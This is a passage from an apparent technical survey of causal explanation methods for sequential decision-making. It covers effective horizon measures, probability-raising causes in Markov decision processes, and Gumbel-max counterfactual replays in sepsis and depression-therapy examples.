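Saulières and colleagues warn that causality can become "highly diluted" as B-HXP works backward. The first intermediate predicate is a possible cause of the outcome, the second is a possible cause of the first, and so on.

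To see how quickly this happens, suppose an early action can affect success only through an intermediate condition. Its effect on success is its effect on that condition multiplied by the condition's effect on success. If a chain has three links and each raises the chance of the next by 0.3, the first action raises the chance of success by 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. B-HXP would report a score for each link, so the early action could seem as important as the last one. This also means we can't compare scores from different windows. The drone's sixth action scored 0.09 and its eleventh 0.063, but the sixth didn't necessarily contribute more to the final result.

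An intermediate predicate can even conflict with the user's condition. The user asked why Bob isn't hungry, but the intermediate predicate requires him to be hungry, because he was hungry just before he ate. Buying a sandwich on the way home could have counted against him in the second window, even though it would have helped reach the original goal.

The search for achievement causes in a plan also works backward, but in that search each new condition is exactly what the next action requires. B-HXP derives its conditions from the state the agent happened to be in. There may be other ways to succeed, so its explanation is best read as one possible route to the outcome.

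### How much lookahead finds the best action

Related research measures how far ahead an agent has to look to choose well. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) bases its measure on a simple algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). At each step, GORP tries every sequence of k actions. After each sequence, it runs m rollouts with random actions until the run ends. It then takes the first action of the sequence with the highest average return.

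With A available actions and runs of T steps, GORP simulates T² · Aᵏ · m steps in total. We can write this as T² · Aᴴ, where

H = k + log_A(m)

The effective horizon is the smallest H with which GORP finds an optimal policy at least half the time. For example, if there are four actions and GORP needs 64 rollouts after looking one action ahead, then H = 1 + log₄(64) = 4. The rollouts take as much computation as searching three more steps exhaustively.

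Later events can matter even when the effective horizon is short. Suppose every correct action earns a reward, but the agent receives all its rewards at the end of the run. The effective horizon is still short because the rollouts continue to the end, where we can see which first action tends to earn more. If we stopped them after a few steps, we would miss every reward. Shortening HXP's horizon likewise misses whatever happens after the cutoff. When only one exact sequence of actions earns any reward, the effective horizon is about as long as the run, because random rollouts almost never find that sequence.

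Laidlaw and colleagues computed the measure for 155 environments without chance events, taken from Atari games, the Procgen games and MiniGrid. In 104 of them, the best action under random rollouts was also the best action for an optimal agent. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, found an optimal policy in 77% of those 104 environments but in only 29% of the other 51.

The effective horizon also predicted how much training PPO needed. In the environments that PPO solved, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual amounts was 0.81, compared with 0.77 when the training needs of DQN, another common algorithm, were used as the prediction. A measure that ignores all rewards beyond a fixed window reached 0.69, but its typical prediction was wrong by a factor of about 110,000, compared with 31 for the effective horizon. On the simpler question of whether DQN would find an optimal policy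 at all, the effective horizon was right 86% of the time and the fixed-window measure 85%.

Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, added chance to the same environments by making each repeat the agent's previous action 25% of the time. In more than half, choosing the action with the best average under random play still earned at least 95% of the best possible return. They also redefined the measure as

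H = k + log_A(1/Δ²)

where Δ is the smallest difference in value between the best action and the next best in any state, and returns range from 0 to 1. With k = 1, this difference is a contribution score against the best alternative, assuming that the agent acts at random afterwards. With four actions, a difference of 0.1 gives H = 4.3 and a difference of 0.01 gives H = 7.6. Small contributions lengthen the effective horizon for the same reason that they take many rollouts to detect.

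### When random rollouts give the wrong score

Random rollouts can identify a good action without measuring how much it contributes. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves that choosing the action with the highest success rate under random play is optimal if each action has only one possible outcome, no two sequences of actions lead to the same state, and every ending is either right or wrong. Writing out a solution to a math problem meets these conditions. The proof works because a success rate above 0 means at least one correct continuation exists, and the agent can keep choosing actions with such a continuation until it finishes.

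But the success rates depend on how many continuations are correct. Suppose one opening step has 500 correct continuations out of 1,000 and another has only one. Their reach probabilities under random play are 0.5 and 0.001, a difference of almost 0.5. For an agent that never makes a mistake afterwards, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is 0.

Random rollouts can also favor the wrong action when endings aren't simply right or wrong. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2026) describes a mountain race with two trails. The ridge trail forks, with one branch leading to certain success and the other into a chasm. The forest trail gives a 75% chance of success whichever way the runner turns. If the runner picks branches at random, the ridge has a reach probability of 0.5 and scores −0.25 against the forest, but if the runner knows the way, its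 reach probability is 1 and it scores 0.25.

Looking further ahead doesn't gradually settle which move is best, either. Karwowski and Douglas construct another problem in which the favored opening move changes when the lookahead before assuming random play increases from two actions to three. They conclude that choosing the right amount of lookahead requires knowing how long the run will last.

Karwowski and Douglas also compared the effective horizon with what they call incoherence, which measures how far an agent's choices ignore its own later behavior. Across 140 small random problems, the correlation was weak, at 0.244 (95% confidence interval 0.082 to 0.394), so one measure accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. This doesn't contradict the earlier results on PPO and DQN, because the experiment didn't test how much training an agent needs. The effective horizon was also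 hard to compute. Even for problems with at most 122 states, they had to estimate it by simulation, because the available upper bounds were too loose.

Other recent work shows that such measures can miss some of what makes a task hard to learn. Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025), in *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, found that the same environment can be much harder to learn from images than from a list of numbers. The effective horizon is the same in both cases because it depends only on the underlying states and actions. Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026), in *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, tested two other measures that also rely on random policies. One rated a two-joint robot arm as easier to control than a one-joint arm, although the two-joint arm took longer to learn.

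The effective horizon therefore helps predict whether random exploration will find good actions, but it doesn't determine which horizon to use when explaining a particular run. That choice depends on the user's deadline and on what the agent does after the action, so the rollouts should follow the agent's own policy.

### Checking several horizons

The simplest precaution is to compute the scores at several horizons, which takes no more simulation than computing them at the longest one. We run every rollout to the longest horizon and record the step at which it first meets the condition. The share of rollouts that have met it by step 5 is the reach probability for a horizon of 5, and so on for the other horizons. If the condition has to hold at a particular step, we instead record at every step whether it holds.

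We can then report the actions whose scores change sign or rank by more than the sampling error. For the courier, we would report that taking the bridge lowers the chance of delivery within five steps but raises it within ten. Waiting has a negative score at both horizons, so one statement is enough.

We can also check a backward explanation by using rollouts to estimate how each action that B-HXP keeps scores for the user's original condition over the rest of the run. If an action scores highly for an intermediate predicate but close to 0 for the original condition, it helped the agent reach a state that made little difference to the outcome.

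## Causes that hold under every policy: probability raising in Markov decision processes

The scores so far assume that we know the agent's policy. *Foundations of Probability-Raising Causality in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Piribauer and Ziemek, 2022) defines causes that hold under every policy. Each cause is a set of states, such as those in which the courier is at the ford. The effect is also a set of states and can be a success or a failure.

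### Raising the probability of an effect

The definition rests on two principles:

- A cause raises the probability of its effect: P(effect | cause) > P(effect).
- A cause comes before its effect.

Probability raising goes back to the philosophers Hans Reichenbach (1956) and Patrick Suppes (1970). It requires only that the effect would have been less likely without the cause, which is weaker than the familiar requirement that the effect would not have happened at all.

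Baier and colleagues require the inequality to hold under every policy that has some chance of reaching the cause. To make sure that causes come first, they assume that a run ends when it reaches an effect state, and they don't allow effect states in the cause. The inequality can then apply to a set of states in two ways:

- A **strict cause** raises the probability state by state. For each state c in the set, the effect must be more likely than usual in runs where c is the first state of the set that the agent reaches.
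- A **global cause** raises the probability as a whole. The effect must be more likely than usual in runs that reach any state in the set.

Suppose road closures on a stormy day send the courier to the ford, the bridge or a mountain road with equal probability. Let the effect be the loss of the parcel, which happens 90% of the time at the ford and 40% at the bridge. On the mountain road, the courier can drive fast and lose the parcel 20% of the time, or drive slowly and lose it 10% of the time. Its overall chance of losing the parcel is then between (0.9 + 0.4 + 0.1)/3 ≈ 0.47 and (0.9 + 0.4 + 0.2)/3 = 0.5, depending on its policy.

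If the courier reaches either river crossing, its chance of losing the parcel is (0.9 + 0.4)/2 = 0.65. This is above 0.5, so the two crossings together are a global cause. They are not a strict cause, because the chance at the bridge is only 0.4, which is below the overall chance under every policy. The ford, at 0.9, is a strict cause by itself.

The bridge fails the test even though it is at least twice as dangerous as the mountain road, because the overall chance of loss includes the many parcels lost at the ford, which makes the bridge look safe by comparison. The advantage has the same weakness, since it compares an action with the policy's own average.

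Every strict cause is also a global cause, because if several probabilities are all above the overall chance, their average is too. Conversely, every global cause contains at least one state that is a cause by itself. Global causes are still useful when we can't treat the states separately. For example, a sensor that detects only water can't distinguish the ford from the bridge.

A state can also pass both tests without causing any harm. Suppose the road to the ford passes a flood warning sign. Reaching the sign raises the chance of losing the parcel to 0.9, so it counts as a strict cause, but removing the sign would not save any parcels. With only one policy, strict causes are nearly the same as what the computer scientist Samantha Kleinberg calls "prima facie" causes, meaning causes at first sight.

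### Why the strict condition is easier to check

Let r be the probability that the agent reaches the cause, p the probability of the effect once it has, and u the probability that the effect happens without the cause. The overall probability of the effect is then rp + u, and the condition p > rp + u becomes

(1 − r) · p > u

A higher p makes this easier to satisfy. The hardest case is therefore a policy that makes the effect as unlikely as possible after reaching the cause, and it is enough to check policies of this kind. For a single state c, the check has three steps:

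1. Compute w, the lowest probability of the effect that any policy can achieve from c.
2. Compute q, the highest probability of the effect that any policy can achieve from the start, assuming that it is w after c.
3. If q is below w, the state is a cause. If q is above w, it is not. If they are equal, it is a cause only if no policy that achieves q ever reaches c.

Both the ford and the bridge have a q of 0.5, so the ford passes with a w of 0.9 and the bridge fails with a w of 0.4. Standard algorithms compute w and q in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Checking a strict cause means repeating the test for each of its states.

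With a global cause, p becomes an average over the states in the set, weighted by how often the agent reaches each one. Because these weights depend on the policy, the condition multiplies two quantities that both change with the policy. Baier and colleagues describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. A policy that breaks the condition then corresponds to a solution of a system of inequalities, one of which is quadratic.

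They prove that checking a global cause is in coNP. This means that if a set is not a global cause, there is a short proof of this that can be verified in polynomial time, although finding the proof may take much longer. A conference version, *On probability-raising causality in Markov decision processes* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2022), had shown only that polynomial memory is enough for the check. Neither result rules out a fast algorithm. If the policy is fixed, both kinds of cause take polynomial time to check.

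Checking whether a candidate is a cause requires testing policies that can act differently on different visits to the same state. In one of Baier and colleagues' examples, the candidate cause sends the agent back to a state where it has already chosen between two actions. The first action leads to the effect half the time and to the candidate cause otherwise, and the second leads to the effect a quarter of the time. Every policy without memory that can reach the candidate satisfies the condition. But a policy that takes the first action on the first visit and the second action on the second visit has a 5/16 chance of the effect overall and only a 1/4 chance after the candidate, so the candidate is not a cause.

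### How much of the effect a cause covers

The ford and the pair of crossings are both global causes of lost parcels, but they cover different shares of the losses. Baier and colleagues compare causes with measures from statistics that normally describe how well a test predicts an outcome:

- **Precision** is the share of runs through the cause that end in the effect.
- **Recall** is the share of runs ending in the effect that went through the cause.
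- The **coverage ratio** is the number of effects that came after the cause divided by the number that happened without it.
- The **f-score** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are high.

The table gives the expected results for 300 stormy-day trips by a courier that drives fast on the mountain road.

| | Ford | Ford and bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels lost after reaching the cause | 90 | 130 |
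| Parcels safe after reaching the cause | 10 | 70 |
| Parcels lost without reaching the cause | 60 | 20 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Coverage ratio | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| F-score | 0.72 | 0.74 |

A cause's recall, coverage ratio and f-score are each defined as the lowest value under any policy. The table shows these lowest values, because driving fast adds the most losses away from the river. The pair has a slightly higher f-score even though the bridge is not a cause by itself. Including the bridge accounts for 40 more losses but adds 60 false alarms.

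Taking the lowest value can make the measures useless, because the recall and the f-score are both 0 if some policy can bring about the effect without ever reaching the cause. This would happen to both causes in the table if the courier could always take the mountain road, however rarely it lost a parcel there.

Computing these measures for a given cause takes polynomial time. Finding the best cause can be harder:

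| Task | Strict causes | Global causes |
|---|---|---|
| Check a given set | Polynomial time | In coNP |
| Find the set with the best recall | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Find the set with the best f-score | Polynomial memory | NP-hard |

To find the strict cause with the best recall, we collect every state that is a cause by itself and keep those the agent can reach without first passing through another. If the road to the ford passes the warning sign, this method keeps the sign and drops the ford, since the sign comes first and covers the same losses. The result is useful for predicting losses but misleading for deciding what to repair.

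### Treating an action as a cause

Baier and colleagues also show how to test whether an action a in state s is a cause. They make two copies of the process, both starting in s. The first copy allows only a in s, and the second allows every action there except a. A new starting state leads to each copy with probability 1/2. The action raises the probability of the effect if s in the first copy is a strict cause.

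Let x be the probability of the effect in the first copy and y the probability in the second. The overall probability is (x + y)/2, which is less than x exactly when y is less than x. In the paper's example, x is 1/4 and y is 0, so the overall probability is 1/8 and the action passes.

The policy can behave differently in the two copies, so the test compares the lowest possible x with the highest possible y. An action passes only if it makes the effect more likely under the worst later policy than any alternative does under the best. Its contribution score against the best alternative is then positive under every later policy. The method doesn't work if the agent can return to s, because it is then unclear on which visit the agent has to take the action.

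Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah (2020) express the same question in a hyperlogic, a logic whose formulas can compare several policies at once. As Baier and colleagues describe it, their formula states that the effect is more likely under policies that take the action than under policies that don't. Comparing policies this way is closer to an intervention than checking whether P(effect | cause) > P(effect), a condition that even the flood warning sign satisfies. But the comparison isolates the action's effect only if the policies otherwise behave the same way.

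### How one odd policy can defeat an evident cause

Baier and colleagues acknowledge that requiring the condition to hold under every policy is "fairly strong" and often means that no cause exists. Suppose the courier could also throw the parcel away before setting out on a stormy day. A courier that does this on nine trips out of ten, and otherwise sets out as before, loses about 95% of its parcels. The ford's 90% is now below the overall chance of loss, so the ford no longer counts as a cause, even though it is as dangerous as before and nobody would use such a policy. Always throwing the parcel away would not have this effect, because the test ignores policies that never reach the ford.

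The requirement is even harder to meet when the effect is a success. If the agent can always stop and wait, the lowest probability of success from any state before the goal is 0, so no such state can be a cause of reaching the goal. The definition suits failures better. The lowest probability of failure is the probability when the agent does its best to avoid failing, so a strict cause is a state from which failure remains unusually likely even then.

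Baier and colleagues suggest restricting the policies. A user can require, for example, that the agent alternate between two actions in some state, or take one of them on every third visit. The program then combines this rule with the model and runs the same checks. After an accident, the rule can come from log files that show which actions the agent took. In the courier example, the user could exclude policies under which the courier throws parcels away, and the ford would again be a cause. The result depends on which policies the user considers realistic, so a report should list the ones it excludes.

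### Searching for the actual cause of a failure

Strict and global causes apply to a system as a whole. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour, 2025) instead searches for the cause of a particular failure, using a definition adapted from the philosopher Luke Fenton-Glynn. Under this definition, the cause and the effect must both be possible in the actual scenario. The effect must also be less likely in every alternative scenario that lacks the cause but agrees with the actual one on a chosen set of other facts. The method needs a fixed policy and a model in which no state can recur.

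The running example is a car that has to build up speed in a valley to reach a flag on a hill. Noise puts the car in one of two states after its first step, each with probability 0.5. In one, the car is slower and further from the flag. The car passes through this slower state and then fails to reach the flag with probability 0.345, and it fails without passing through that state with probability 0.15, so the slower state is the cause of failure.

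These figures do not depend on how often the car reaches each state. Suppose the car reached a third state once in 100 runs and always failed afterwards. The probability of reaching that state and then failing would be only 0.01, so the state would not count as a cause if the probability of failing without reaching it were 0.15. It would count under the probability-raising principle, because reaching it raises the probability of failure to 1.

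The published formula also differs from the example. It requires only that failure is possible after the candidate state, so it compares 0.15 with the 0.5 chance of reaching that state instead of with 0.345. A state that the car reaches half the time would satisfy the formula even if it led to failure only once in 1,000 visits.

Rafieioskouei and colleagues give the formula to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying logical and arithmetic conditions. This is slow for large models, so they also try merging similar states into groups. States in the same group can have different transition probabilities, so the program can calculate only a range for each probability. It accepts a cause if the lowest probability with the cause is above the highest probability without it. If it finds no cause, it splits a group and tries again. In the car example, the first grouping gave 0.1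 with the cause and 0.15 without it, so the program could not accept the cause. Splitting one group into three restored the original values of 0.345 and 0.15.

The tests also included a lunar lander and a simulated F-16 autopilot that had to reach a target speed or altitude. The table shows the largest model for each task, using the faster of two rules for choosing which group to split.

| Task | States | Time without grouping | Time with grouping |
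|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 27,547 | 18 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| Lunar lander | 47,915 | 39 seconds | 10 seconds |
| F-16, target speed | 13,842 | 2 hours 40 minutes | 6.6 minutes |
| F-16, target altitude | 6,535 | 2 hours 4 minutes | 5.3 minutes |

The F-16 models took longest despite having fewer states, because their runs are longer and branch less. The original simulators contain no chance events, so Rafieioskouei and colleagues added noise with randomly generated probabilities. The causes they found therefore depend on this noise, which was not based on measured turbulence.

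In one run, an F-16 had to climb from 1,000 to 1,400 feet and failed. The cause was a state at 1,293 feet from which it was certain to exceed a G-force limit. Rafieioskouei and colleagues explain that the aircraft had climbed so fast that the autopilot corrected abruptly. But in the alternative scenario, an aircraft that had reached 1,349 feet at the same stage succeeded, so the fast climb can't be the whole explanation. The solver identifies which state is the cause, but not which of that state's features matter.

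### Finding the features that matter

In *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*, Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026) look for causes among the features of a state. They first compute the best probability that any policy can achieve from each state, such as the lowest chance that an electric taxi runs out of battery. The effect is a range of these values, such as those for which the taxi is relatively safe. A cause is a combination of conditions that guarantees the effect but would no longer do so if any condition were dropped.

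In their taxi example, one such combination is that the battery is not empty and the taxi is in the corner with the charging station. Whether the taxi has a passenger makes no difference. These causes are sufficient conditions for a state to have a high or low value under the best policy, not probability-raising causes in Baier and colleagues' sense. They explain why a situation is safe or dangerous, but not how much each action contributes.

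Schmidt and colleagues use the causes to shrink the model, by merging states that satisfy the same ones. The taxi has 93 states on a 3 × 3 grid and about 10 million on a 100 × 100 grid, so merging could save a lot of computation. They compare three ways of choosing the transition probabilities for a merged state:

- **Averaging** the probabilities of the original states is simple but can be badly wrong. In a small example where the best chance of reaching the goal is 0.6, merging two states changes it to 0.5 and merging three changes it to 1.
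- **Intervals** keep the lowest and highest probability of each transition, and the resulting range always contains the correct value.
- **A game** lets an imaginary opponent choose which of the original states the agent is in. This also gives a range that contains the correct value, and the range was usually narrower in the tests.

Using one set of causes reduced 13 of 14 benchmark models to fewer than 20% of their states. Repeating the process for several ranges of values gave larger models but better results, producing narrow ranges in 10 models and good policies in 5. A more common approach, which drops a variable only if it never matters, left 38% of the benchmark models unchanged.

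The method's main drawback is that it must solve the full model before it can find the causes. Finding them is also slow, and several attempts on models with about 100,000 states timed out after 12 hours. Schmidt and colleagues therefore took causes from models with about 10,000 states and applied them to versions with up to about a million. This shrank the larger models to less than 20% of their original size. The resulting policy was close to optimal in several of them, but as bad as the worst possible policy in others.

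## Holding chance events fixed: treatment decisions in a sepsis simulator

A patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, dies after receiving treatment A. Contribution scores and probability-raising causes can show which treatment works better for patients in that condition. But a doctor reviewing the death may want to know whether this patient would have lived on treatment B. To answer that, we have to keep the chance events in the case the same and change only the treatment.

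### Replaying a run with the same noise

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, treat the decision process as a structural causal model. Each new state follows from an equation:

Sₜ₊₁ = f(Sₜ, Aₜ, Uₜ)

Here Sₜ is the state at step t, Aₜ is the action and Uₜ is a noise term. The noise contains all the randomness of that step, so anyone who knew Uₜ could work out the next state exactly. For a patient, it might represent how the body happened to respond that hour. Finding a counterfactual then takes three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction:

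1. Infer which values of the noise fit what happened in the run.
2. Change the action.
3. Replay the run with the inferred noise.

Suppose treatment A saves 60% of patients and B saves 90%. The noise U is a hidden number, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Patients on A survive if U is at most 0.6, and patients on B survive if it is at most 0.9. Our patient died on A, so U must be between 0.6 and 1. B would have worked for three quarters of that range, so the chance that it would have saved this patient is 75%. This is lower than the 90% chance for a new patient because a death on A is evidence of a hard case.

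In a longer run, we infer the noise at every step. The replay is identical to the record until the changed action. After that, the policy responds to the new states, but the noise at each step still has to be consistent with what happened in the record.

We can calculate a contribution score as the actual outcome, 1 or 0, minus the replay's chance of success. For this patient, A scores 0 − 0.75 = −0.75 against B. If we instead force each treatment on a new patient, A's score is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3.

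### Three models that fit the same data

The figure of 75% assumes that the same hidden number decides the outcome of both treatments, which no experiment can check. Suppose that A and B each succeed half the time, and that A succeeded for our patient. Here are three models of how chance decides the outcome:

- Both treatments depend on one coin and succeed on heads. B would have succeeded with probability 1.
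- Both depend on one coin, but A succeeds on heads and B on tails. B would have succeeded with probability 0.
- Each treatment has its own coin. B would have succeeded with probability 0.5.

The table shows what each model implies for 100 patients who received A.

| Model | A worked, and B would have too | A failed, but B would have worked | Total successes on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared coin | 50 | 0 | 50 |
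| Opposite faces | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Separate coins | 25 | 25 | 50 |

A trial can measure only the last column, because each patient receives one treatment at a time. A bigger trial would only give a more precise estimate of the same 50% figure. Oberst and Sontag prove more generally that averaging the counterfactual returns over all recorded runs gives the new policy's ordinary expected return. The choice of causal model therefore affects which patients we conclude B would have saved, but not how many we expect to survive on B.

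With more than two outcomes, some models also give strange answers. In one of Oberst and Sontag's examples, an action can lead to four states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action taken | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Alternative | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Suppose the noise is a number between 0 and 1, and each state occupies a segment of that range whose length equals the state's probability. The action taken led to state 2. With the same noise, the alternative action would have led to state 3 if the segments are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, but to state 4 if the order is 1, 2, 4, 3. The first result is odd, because the alternative makes state 3 less likely than the action taken did and leaves the probability of state 2 unchanged.

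### The stability condition and the Gumbel-max model

To rule out such answers, Oberst and Sontag propose a condition called counterfactual stability. Let i be the outcome that occurred and j another outcome. Their probabilities are pᵢ and pⱼ under the action taken, and p′ᵢ and p′ⱼ under the alternative. The outcome may change from i to j only if

p′ⱼ / pⱼ > p′ᵢ / pᵢ

In the example, the ratio is 1 for state 2, 0 for state 1, 0.83 for state 3 and 2.5 for state 4. The replay can therefore end only in state 2 or state 4.

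The Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. It gives every outcome j a score of log pⱼ + gⱼ, and the outcome with the highest score occurs. The noise gⱼ is −log(−log uⱼ), where uⱼ is a random number between 0 and 1. With this formula, each outcome j has the highest score with probability pⱼ. To infer the noise, we can draw many sets of g values and keep those in which the recorded outcome has the highest score. We then replace each pⱼ with p′ⱼ and recompute the scores with the same g values. In the four-state example, the result is state 2 about 77% of the time and state 4 about 23% of the time.

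When a step has only two outcomes, stability alone determines the answer. It gives the shared coin when A and B are equally good, and 75% for the patient who died on A. In both cases, switching treatments changes the result for as few patients as possible, so anyone who uses this model assumes that most outcomes would have stayed the same.

With three or more outcomes, several models can satisfy stability. Oberst and Sontag left open whether Gumbel-max was the only one that works for any set of probabilities, and *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* (Haugh and Singal, 2022) showed that it is not. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) instead trains a model from a wider family to give estimates with low variance. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) notes that Gumbel-max is unique if we assume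 that each outcome's score is a fixed number plus noise drawn independently from the same distribution. That assumption is harder to defend for a patient's body than for a language model, which samples its words in a known way and may suit it better (a later section covers replays of coding agents).

Stability can also allow answers that a doctor would reject. In Haugh and Singal's example, untreated patients have a bad, better or best outcome with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Treatment changes these to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Suppose we know that the treatment never harms anyone, and an untreated patient had the "better" outcome. The ratio of treated to untreated probability is 0.67 for "better" and 1 for "bad", so stability allows that treatment would have made this patient worse. Gumbel-max gives that a probability of about 6%. Haugh and Singal recommend adding medical knowledge, such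 as the fact that the treatment never harms anyone, to the model directly.

### A treatment policy that looked better than it was

Oberst and Sontag tested their method in a simple sepsis simulator. A patient has four vital signs: heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose. At each step, the policy can use antibiotics, mechanical ventilation and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The patient dies if three vital signs are abnormal at once, and goes home if all four are normal and treatment has stopped. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more.

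They simulated 1,000 patients for up to 20 steps each, using a policy that took a random action 5% of the time and the optimal action otherwise. They then deleted glucose and diabetes from the records, estimated transition probabilities from the remaining data, and trained a new policy on the resulting model. As they intended, the new policy did worse than the original in the simulator, but two standard methods of evaluating it from the records estimated that it would do better. The counterfactual replays overestimated it by about as much because they used the same faulty transition probabilities.

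The replays were still useful for finding the fault. Oberst and Sontag replayed each patient five times under the new policy and compared the most common result with the recorded outcome. About 10% of the patients had died in the record but went home in the replay, so a doctor could start by reviewing their charts.

For one of these patients, the new policy would have stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low. The model didn't include glucose and had learned that patients usually go home if treatment stops when the other three vital signs are normal, so all five replays ended in discharge. A doctor with the full chart would see that stopping treatment was dangerous.

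Five replays are too few for a reliable verdict on each patient, as Oberst and Sontag acknowledge. If the model gives a patient a 30% chance of discharge and a 70% chance of death, at least three of the five replays will still end in discharge about 16% of the time. The experiment also tests the Gumbel-max assumption only weakly, because the missing glucose data would have distorted the replays under other noise models too.

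### Finding the best run with a few changes

A doctor may also want to know which decisions to reconsider. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, search for the best sequence of actions that differs from the recorded one in at most k places. They use Gumbel-max to compute the transition probabilities for the replay. These probabilities vary from step to step because the record gives different information about the noise at each one.

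The search works backward from the end of the run. Let h(s, r, c) be the highest expected reward over the last r steps, starting from state s with c changes left. At each step the program compares two options:

- Keep the recorded action, collect its reward and continue with h(s′, r − 1, c).
- Take the best other action, collect its reward and continue with h(s′, r − 1, c − 1).

In both cases it averages over the possible next states s′ and then picks the better option. The running time is proportional to n²mTk, where n is the number of states, m the number of actions and T the length of the run. In tests with 20 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, estimating the replay's transition probabilities took 62 seconds per run.

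Tsirtsis and colleagues applied the search to 73 patients who had each received 10 to 20 weekly sessions of cognitive behavioral therapy for depression. The state was one of five severity levels, and the action was one of 11 discussion themes. Changing up to three themes per patient would have improved the outcome by more than 3% for only 20% of patients.

For one patient, the expected improvement was 9.5%. The search most often changed the sessions at steps 10, 13 and 16. By step 10, the patient had begun to get worse after a partial recovery. The search repeatedly replaced cognitive restructuring, which works on a patient's thoughts, with behavioral activation, which works on daily activities. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the original trial found this sensible because restructuring is very difficult when depression is severe.

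This evidence is encouraging but weak. Tsirtsis and colleagues had to estimate the effects of 55 combinations of severity and theme from at most 1,460 sessions. If therapists chose themes partly because of something the severity score didn't measure, the estimates are also confounded.

A decision wasn't necessarily a mistake just because a different one would have turned out better. If the courier takes the bridge on a morning when its barrier jams, the search may return the ford as the better route, even though the bridge was the right choice given what the courier could have known.

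Measurements such as blood pressure take continuous values, which need a different model. *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces* (Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2023) assumes that only one value of the noise could have produced each recorded change. Suppose a model predicts a blood pressure of 70 after one dose and 80 after a different dose, and noise is added to the prediction. If the first dose led to 64, the noise was −6, so the other dose would have led to 74. The replay therefore has only one possible outcome.

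But this certainty comes from the model. When several noise variables act together, different models of this kind can fit the same data and give different replays. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that the data determine the replay in a narrower class of models, where each measurement has its own noise variable. Finding the best sequence is also harder with continuous states. They prove it is NP-hard, though their search method was fast on real intensive-care data.

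### When the recorded run stops mattering

As a replay moves further from the patient's record, the record may become less informative about it. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024) point out in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* that a replay can eventually become an ordinary forecast, with nothing specific to the original patient.

With Gumbel-max, this happens when the replay reaches a state and action whose possible next states don't include any that were possible in the recorded step. The record contains no information about the noise for those next states, so the program draws new noise. A long replay that starts as a counterfactual may therefore turn into a set of rollouts. Kazemi and colleagues limit the search to policies that keep the replay dependent on the record. This rules out some policies with higher rewards, but in their experiments they could still find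 optimal or nearly optimal ones.

### Separating the treatment from later responses

Changing one treatment also changes the decisions that follow it. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic et al., 2024) divides an action's effect between these later decisions and the patient's own response. In its version of the sepsis simulator, an AI recommends one of eight treatments in each round, and a clinician accepts or overrides it.

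In one run, the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation of ventilation at step 10, and the patient's treatment failed. Triantafyllou and colleagues estimate that it would have succeeded with probability 0.82 if the clinician had chosen vasopressors instead. They divide this effect by adding an intermediate scenario:

| Treatment at step 10 | Later treatments | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
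| Ventilation | As recorded | 0 |
| Ventilation | Those that would have followed vasopressors | 0.374 |
| Vasopressors | Those that would have followed vasopressors | 0.82 |

The later decisions account for 0.374, or 45.6% of the total. The remaining 0.446, or 54.4%, comes from the changed treatment's effect on the patient.

The order of the changes matters. If we first switched to vasopressors and left the later treatments as recorded, we might get a different division, because some later treatments may help only after vasopressors. In a grid-world experiment, measuring each effect separately, starting from the recorded run both times, gave two numbers that did not add up to the total effect.

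Triantafyllou and colleagues then divide the 0.374 between the AI and the clinician using the Shapley value, which the next section explains. The AI's later recommendations get the larger share. The researchers suggest that a clinician who could not have predicted those recommendations should bear 73.5% of the blame for the decision at step 10.

They also tested the method on 600 failed runs and found 8,728 alternative actions that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. When they measured the AI's and the clinician's contributions separately, the sum differed from the combined effect by up to 95%, whereas the Shapley shares always added up to the combined effect. The clinician's share fell as the clinician accepted more of the AI's recommendations, and reached 0 when the clinician accepted all of them.

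These results assume noise monotonicity, which means that the possible outcomes have a fixed order and a higher noise value never moves the outcome down that order. In the four-state example, two orders gave different answers, so the 0.82 may also depend on the order. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that future work could use bounds instead of single numbers.

### Bounds that hold under every causal model

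Bounds are the lowest and highest answers that any causal model consistent with the data can give. Haugh and Singal's main example is a woman who dies of breast cancer after her insurer wrongly refuses to pay for mammograms. A court wants to know the chance that regular mammograms would have saved her. Haugh and Singal search for the causal models that give the lowest and highest values for this chance, and can exclude models that contradict medical knowledge.

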